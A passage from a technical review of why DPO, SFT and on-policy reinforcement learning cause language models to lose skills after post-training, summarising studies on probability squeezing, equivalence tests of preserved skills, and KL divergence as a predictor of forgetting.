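To check this on real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all the paraphrases they tracked became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the most likely token, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which is more than developers normally use. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

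Their remedy is to include the rejected answers in SFT, so that those answers are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained model with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude. They didn't run capability benchmarks.

Later papers disagree about whether DPO itself causes the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one effect and attributes it to the updates against rejected answers, whose errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, attributes squeezing to rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. On this view, preference training does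 not inherently cause squeezing, and limiting the updates against such answers should prevent it.

### Mathematics scores under four kinds of data

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a related explanation on mathematics in *3D-Properties*. They argue that DPO first lowers the probability of rejected answers much faster than it raises that of chosen ones, then does little except suppress rejected answers, and finally spreads probability over answers outside the preference data. In a toy model with four prompts and ten answers, the chosen answers first gained probability and later lost it.

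Part of their argument depends on whether the slope of the loss is measured with respect to probabilities or log-probabilities. The slope with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With respect to log-probabilities, however, the slope is equally steep for both answers, and in an appendix they report token-level gradients of similar size.

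In the experiments on real models, the researchers trained Baichuan2 models with 13 billion and 33 billion parameters on 5,826 pairs of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, varying who wrote the solutions. GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions, and the table gives the percentage that received full marks on MATH and on a second test, SuperCLUE-Math.

| Chosen solutions | Rejected solutions | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
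| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | – | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Training on the model's own solutions gave the best results, and training on outside solutions sometimes lowered scores. When both solutions in each preference pair came from outside, the smaller model lost 6.8 points on SuperCLUE-Math and nearly half of its MATH score, but the larger model gained 2.9 points on MATH. The smaller model never trained on its own solutions. The researchers reused the larger model's, so the smaller model's gains may partly come from imitating a better model.

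The changes in probability don't match the losses in accuracy in a simple way. The chosen solutions became less likely only in the best-scoring runs, where both solutions came from Baichuan2-33B. In the other runs they became more likely, even where accuracy fell, so a drop in their probability is a poor warning sign on its own. The rejected solutions lost probability most slowly in the best runs, as Yan and colleagues predict, but their probability fell less in the smaller model's worst run than in its two middle-scoring runs.

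### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

In mathematics, a wrong solution is often a right one with a single slip. Suppose the chosen solution is "3 boxes of 12 make 36 eggs, and taking away 5 leaves 31", and the rejected one says 38 and 33. DPO treats the parts of this pair in three ways:

- Before the first wrong number, the text is identical, so its contributions to the gradient cancel exactly.
- At the number itself, DPO pushes 36 up and 38 down, as intended.
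- After it, the words "eggs, and taking away 5 leaves" appear in both solutions. DPO pushes them up after 36 and down after 38.

The model represents the two contexts almost identically, so the last two pushes interfere. If it assigns the words a lower probability after the wrong number, the downward push can be stronger, and the model becomes less likely to write the ordinary words of a correct solution.

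Pal and colleagues, who proposed a variant called DPO-Positive in 2024, suggested that training on pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits lowers the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback didn't support edit distance as a general predictor of this drop, though that dataset may contain few pairs this close. In Razin and colleagues' theory, the drop depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, and near-identical solutions could still have similar representations.

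The usual remedy is to add a term for the chosen answer's own likelihood. DPO-Positive penalises the model only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, also from 2024, builds pairs from the model's correct and incorrect reasoning and adds an SFT term on the correct reasoning throughout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

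With the extra term, a small update changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$(c+\gamma)\,\|g_w\|^2 - c\; g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

In the "No" and "Never" example at $\beta = 0.1$, a $\gamma$ above about 0.15 makes the chosen answer's probability rise at the start. As the margin grows, $c$ shrinks while $\gamma$ stays the same, so the protection becomes relatively stronger.

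There is some evidence that adding an SFT term helps. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised refusals more. In Rashidinejad and Tian's HelpSteer2 runs, DPO alone lowered the GSM8K score, while DPO with a similar term raised it. But the term also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, which can itself cause forgetting.

### Yuan's test of three skills

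*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) measured how DPO with a likelihood term affects skills that need exact answers. Yuan started with a Qwen3.5-4B model that had been through SFT on questions about company filings, then trained added weights equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters for 180 steps, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The loss used average log-probability per token so that long answers would not dominate.

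In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers and dates. The other 171 paired a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model has to find a company's stock symbol, the section of a filing and its date. In the JSON task, it has to write a tool call in a structured format. In the routing task, it has to sort a request into one of five categories and reply with only the label.

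Yuan used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. Many studies instead report "no significant difference" when they have too little data to detect one. Yuan counted a skill as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within five points of zero, both when computed across training runs and when computed across questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to show a change within five points individually. Yuan fixed these rules before running six of the eight random seeds. The other two repeated pilot runs.

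| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

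Extraction passed, but the JSON task narrowly failed because one interval extended past −5. Most of the new JSON errors were wrong stock symbols, so the loss was small but real. Routing collapsed in every run, and the average loss across the six new seeds alone was slightly larger, at 32.5 points.

Routing accuracy had fallen to 58.7% by the time the preference margin reached about 3, then recovered slightly as the margin more than doubled to 6.7. At the low point, nearly 20% of replies were not valid labels, and some were inventions such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, this share had dropped to about 11%, but another 26% of replies were valid labels for the wrong category. The final loss of accuracy therefore came mostly from sorting requests incorrectly.

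Extraction also appeared to collapse, but only because the model had started to write "1" instead of "Item 1", which strict string matching marked wrong. At the same intermediate point, average accuracy was 0.616 with strict matching and 0.988 after Yuan normalised the section names. Yuan had found this problem in the pilot and fixed the scoring rule before the main runs.

The cause of the routing loss is less clear. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. This fits the squeezing effect and rules out a large drop in the chosen answers' probability as the cause. But DPO's push towards the chosen answers, its push away from the rejected ones, and the likelihood term were all changing the weights at once. The likelihood term trained the model to write 200-word analyses, which could itself harm a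 task that needs a one-label reply. Yuan would have needed a run without the likelihood term to separate these effects, and a run with only that term would also have helped.

Yuan hypothesises that routing suffered most because its terse format is least like the long answers in the preference data. Three tasks are too few to test this. The preference data contained no extraction examples either, although they covered many of the same companies and filing sections. SFT had also included only 130 routing examples, so DPO may have overwritten a skill the model had learned only weakly.

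The fall in the correct answers' probabilities doesn't explain the pattern either. Their log-probability fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction, 1.04 on JSON and 1.47 on routing. The fall on JSON was over two thirds as large as on routing, but the loss in accuracy was about an eighth as large. With greedy decoding, the model writes the most probable token, so a correct token can lose a lot of probability without changing the answer, as long as it remains the most probable.

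### How this bears on the reward-maximisation account

These findings weaken the idea that capabilities regress because training pursues reward too far. In the "No" and "Never" example, the chosen answer loses probability from the first update, when the model has barely moved. Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO as well as DPO, so setting a finite target for the shift doesn't prevent displacement. In Yuan's work, routing accuracy stopped falling while the margin kept growing. Pollanen varied $\beta$ and found no steady relationship between how far the model moved and its skill.

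The findings can also be read as a version of the account. The margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and DPO keeps raising it after it has stopped tracking the quality of the model's answers. The margin does not measure the probability of the chosen answer itself or of anything outside the pair. With one-sided labels, it can also grow without limit. On this reading, the first and third premises of the original argument still hold in a changed form, but DPO, rather than RLHF, is the method that optimises with too little constraint.

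RLHF has some protection against this failure. A reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering the score of "Never" doesn't automatically raise that of "Yes". If the model drifted towards "Yes" during reinforcement learning, it would also start to generate that answer, so the reward model and the KL penalty could both counter the drift. PPO and GRPO do lower the probability of poor answers, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO. But the model has just generated those answers, so they are less often the very unlikely ones that cause the strongest squeezing.

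There is still little direct evidence that displacement lowers benchmark scores. The best candidate is Code Llama's collapse on CodeContests after DPO. The model wrote meaningless code, which would be expected if probability had moved to text outside the preference pairs, but the researchers didn't measure where the probability went.

Changes inside a model can also have little effect on its scores. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small chat models on UltraFeedback. In two of them, DPO made it harder to tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's internal activations. Those two models' average MT-Bench scores still rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39 out of 10, and their mathematics scores also rose.

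## Forgetting under on-policy and offline training

Reinforcement learning keeps training a model on answers it has just written, which may be why benchmark scores fell less with PPO than with DPO on matched data. Several studies since 2025 have tested whether forgetting depends on where the training answers come from. Most compare reinforcement learning with SFT rather than DPO, and reward answers that a program can check.

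### New tasks and old skills in *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and call software tools. They also taught OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot, to pick up a can. For each task, they trained some models with SFT and others with reinforcement learning (GRPO for the language models). The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Both methods used the same prompts, but the SFT answers came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones.

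The researchers trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and SFT, then compared only the best trade-offs between new and old skills, because a badly chosen setting can make either method appear to cause forgetting. With reinforcement learning, scores on six benchmarks of old skills, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, hardly moved as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, those scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks. The trade-off looked the same when the researchers repeated SFT on chemistry with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

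Training changed the models' internal representations as well as their answer format. The researchers fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the trained models and compared their representations with the original model's, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task.

### KL divergence as a predictor

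Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting under either method. They averaged this divergence over the original model's answers, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. In the language models, a quadratic function of the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

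In a much smaller experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were equally accurate. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, the KL divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

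A correlation like this could arise simply because longer or more aggressive training increases both quantities, but two further tests are harder to explain that way. In one, the researchers ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the original network's own predictions, and the network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, they ran SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the trade-off matched that of reinforcement learning. Offline training can therefore cause little forgetting if its answers are close to what the model would have written anyway.

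### Fresh answers or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could each reduce forgetting. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it pushes down the bad ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **On-policy data** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
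| **Offline data** | SFT | SimPO |

In 1–0 Reinforce, the model generates answers and is trained to imitate the correct ones, and the process then repeats with new answers. SimPO is a direct method that trains the model on pairs of correct and wrong answers. Here the correct answers came from the SFT data and the wrong ones from another model.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy on chemistry with a much smaller KL divergence and forgot less. Training against wrong answers made little difference, so the negative half of a preference pair does not explain why GRPO forgot less, and it did not add to forgetting.

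### Why on-policy updates stay close

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, a probability of 60%, and two correct answers, B and C, 30% and 10%. On-policy training with a reward of 1 or 0 proceeds as follows:

1. The model samples answers, so A, B and C turn up in the proportions 60, 30 and 10.
2. The reward removes A. What remains is 75% B and 25% C, the model's own preferences among correct answers.
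3. Training shifts the model towards this filtered mixture.
4. The model samples again, now with fewer wrong answers, and the cycle repeats until there is nothing left to remove.

The filtered mixture is the closest fully correct distribution to the starting model. If $p$ is the starting distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any distribution over them, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

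The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first term is zero only when $q$ keeps the model's own proportions. SFT is not biased towards this $q$, because it moves the model towards whichever correct answers the dataset contains.

| Target of training | A | B | C | KL from the starting model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| The model's own correct answers | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
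| A dataset containing only B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| A dataset containing only C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, converges to the closest fully correct model under certain conditions, which they acknowledge neural networks don't generally meet. Real training also takes small steps instead of moving all the way to the filtered mixture each time. In a simple version of this example, small steps favour the correct answer that is already more common, so B would end up with more than 75%. Even if B reached 100%, the model would have moved about half as far as it would with a dataset of C alone.

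### A looser link in *Retaining by Doing*

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction-following prompts, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, as well as on competition mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

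| Model and method | Instruction following: gain | Change elsewhere | MMLU: gain | Change elsewhere | Countdown: gain | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, SFT | +25.2 | −27.8 | +11.1 | −38.5 | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4 | −3.4 | +14.6 | +0.2 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | +24.2 | −5.6 | +9.4 | −14.6 | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0 | −0.2 | +8.4 | −0.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

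Two of the five other tests measure safety, so these changes are not purely losses of capability.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not what protected the GRPO models. This goes against the prediction that removing it would worsen the losses, at least for rewards of this kind.

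Training on the model's own answers still caused forgetting when those answers were out of date. In one version of SFT, the original model generated all the answers before training began, and the researchers kept the correct ones. For a similar gain, this caused much more forgetting than GRPO. When the Qwen models instead generated new answers at the start of every pass through the prompts, forgetting was mild or absent.

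Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Qwen-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, at a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points after SFT on outside answers, at a divergence of 9.2. Llama-1B reached a divergence of 70.6 with GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing. Pooling the tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, since Countdown produced divergences up to about 300 times larger than MMLU did. But it doesn't explain the Qwen results, because both come from MMLU.

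A simulation in the same paper shows a limit to this protection. It represented a model's old and new behaviour as two peaks in a probability distribution. On-policy training moved the new peak to its target and left the old one almost untouched, but it began to damage the old peak when the target was further away. A model with only one peak forgot slightly more under on-policy training than under SFT. On-policy training seems to have an advantage only if the model can already do something close to the new task.

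Two other papers report a similar contrast. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics moved a model furthest from its starting point and lowered its scores on other reasoning tests, while GRPO largely preserved them. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained on programming problems with feedback from a "self-teacher", a version of the model itself. Imitating the self-teacher's answers offline caused more forgetting than using the self-teacher to correct the model's own answers.

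### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Two studies from late 2026 dispute that on-policy data is what reduces forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran the training of Llama 8B on MMLU, the case in which Chen and colleagues found the largest loss from SFT. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on the old ones. Developers who choose settings only by the score on the new task would have picked the version that forgot more.

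This criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a range of learning rates. However, SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in their loss and the kind of feedback they use. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, avoided these differences by using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities token by token. The teacher's feedback has the same form whoever writes the answer, so the researchers could vary only who wrote it.

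Llama student models with 1 billion parameters were trained on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Their average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate, which was five times as large. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers mattered far less than the learning rate. In a finer comparison on arithmetic, the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every case, although on-policy training helped students solve harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle.

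This is the cleanest test of how the answers' source affects forgetting, but it covers only students of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each teacher also came from the same model family as its student, so its answers may not have differed much from the student's own. The result still fits the idea that models forget when training moves them too far, because a higher learning rate generally moves a model further. It fits less well with the idea that on-policy data are needed to prevent such movement.

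### Forgetting across a sequence of tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used old or narrow tests, which made reinforcement learning look less prone to forgetting than it is. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five recent tasks in sequence: medical images, finding routes on maps, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 54.8% of the route problems after GRPO training on them, but its score fell to 27.8% after the geometry stage and 17.1% after the final stage.

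The table compares average accuracy immediately after each task with average accuracy on the same tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Model size and method | Right after each task | At the end | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 billion, GRPO without KL penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4 billion, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
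| 4 billion, GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

These results contradict the view that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but they are consistent with the finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT, which lost about twice as much. That comparison is uneven, because the SFT models learned to give only the answer while the others wrote out their reasoning. The models also lost some abilities they had before the sequence began. Across eleven scores on outside benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. With GRPO, its accuracy rose by 8 points on one mathematics test but fell by 21 on questions about everyday photographs.

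In Luo and colleagues' results, the KL penalty reduced forgetting at both model sizes, although they conclude that it fails to do so and only makes new tasks harder to learn. At 2 billion parameters, the model learned so much less with the penalty that it still finished lower than without it. At 4 billion, it learned almost as much and finished 3.7 points higher.

Their explanation for the penalty's weakness is that it acts on the wrong prompts. They prove a bound on how much performance on an earlier task can change:

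$$|\text{change in average reward}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

Here $B$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token on prompts from the earlier task. The bound is Pinsker's inequality applied to whole answers. With a reward of 0 or 1 and the 2,048-token limit used in training, a divergence of 0.00001 nats per token limits the change to ten percentage points. At 0.001 nats, the bound exceeds 100 points and so doesn't restrict the change at all.

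An ordinary KL penalty limits how much the model changes on the current task's prompts, but those prompts do not appear in the bound. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that the penalty protects earlier skills only when the old and new prompts are similar enough. The bound is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it, because it gives only a sufficient condition for keeping a skill. In InstructGPT, even a strong penalty on customer prompts did not fully restore reading-test results, which fits the argument.

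Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, predicted forgetting from prompts on the new task alone. Both findings can be true. If training on one task disturbs other behaviour roughly in proportion to how much the model changes, divergence on the new prompts will rank the runs correctly by amount of forgetting, but it may not predict the effect on a particular old skill.

Luo and colleagues also tried to protect the old behaviour directly. After each task, their method marks the weights that changed most (2.5% of each block in the 4-billion-parameter model) and penalises later changes to them. Final average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without this protection and 56.2% when they marked weights at random. The protected models also had a much smaller KL divergence on prompts from earlier tasks.

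### Skills that a prompt can recover

Some of the abilities that models appear to forget in these studies may be suppressed rather than lost. After SFT on Countdown puzzles, Llama 8B's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. Two passes over 10,000 arithmetic puzzles are unlikely to have erased the model's ability to hold a conversation. It may instead have started to treat every prompt as a puzzle.

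Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed an explanation of this kind in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a language model holds a mixture of behaviours and infers from the prompt which one applies. Fine-tuning can make it infer the wrong one, and a well-chosen prompt can then bring the old skill back. Averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier version also recovered scores after RLHF, but this is weaker evidence that a skill survived, because it partly restores the old weights.

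If suppression explains much of the damage, on-policy training plausibly has an advantage, because the model trains on its own answers and so is less likely to adopt another model's format for everything.

### Learned rewards and DPO

These findings do not automatically transfer to RLHF. When the reward is 1 or 0, many models can earn the maximum reward, and on-policy training tends towards one close to the starting model. A learned reward model gives almost every answer a different score. If it scores A, B and C from the earlier example at 0, 1 and 1.2, the best possible model without a penalty gives C 100%. That model is 2.30 nats from the starting model, as far as SFT on a dataset of C alone would move it. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best model would give C about 71% and be 1.38 nats away. The penalty may therefore matter when training on human preferences, even though Chen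 and colleagues could remove it safely.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses theoretically a method that trains on nearly on-policy answers but strongly favours those with the highest rewards. It finds that without a strong enough KL penalty, the model can still lose lower-reward behaviour. InstructGPT's drop in benchmark scores under PPO also shows that on-policy data alone don't prevent regression.

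The result may also not apply to DPO, because SimPO is the only direct method in the four-way test. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model, and in Rashidinejad and Tian's runs on HelpSteer2 it lost three times as many points on GSM8K as DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained it on pairs in which both answers came from other models, whereas many developers build DPO pairs from the model's own answers.

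DPO has behaved differently from SFT in tests, although both can use fixed data. Thede and colleagues found that DPO caused far less forgetting than SFT, even at the same learning rate. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of large models, reports that SFT could quickly damage general abilities even with a broad mixture of data, and that DPO tends to be much more robust. Its developers therefore use DPO to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In *MetaGDPO* (2025), a version of DPO that compares larger groups of answers beat SFT by nearly 17% and ordinary DPO by only 3% on average across mathematics, common-sense and safety tests, although SFT did better on safety.

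One possible reason is that DPO learns from the difference between two answers. If both have the same style and format, those features largely cancel out, whereas SFT trains the model to copy them. If so, the four-way test may have missed something about pairs with similar answers.

DPO can also train on fresh answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, iterative DPO. Developers first fit a model of people's preferences. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the language model on these pairs before the next round. In the paper's experiments, iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline DPO did, but win rates don't measure forgetting.

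*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) reports capability benchmarks for iterative DPO with a learned preference model as the judge. Training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the model wrote eight answers per prompt in each round. The paper also tested three other methods that train on freshly sampled pairs.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
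| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49.5 | 30.4 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.7 | 28.0 | 64.0 | 54.3 |
| SPPO | 49.9 | 28.1 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| INPO | 46.3 | 28.9 | 64.7 | 54.4 |
| ONPO | 47.8 | 29.9 | 65.5 | 55.4 |

Iterative DPO lowered scores by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, though a gain on TruthfulQA offset most of this in the average. Fresh pairs did not prevent regression. They may have reduced it, but the paper has no run with fixed pairs from the same starting model to test this. The closest comparison is the earlier CodeContests experiment, where Code Llama could still solve a few problems after iterative DPO and none after standard DPO, but that experiment measured the skill being trained, not older ones.
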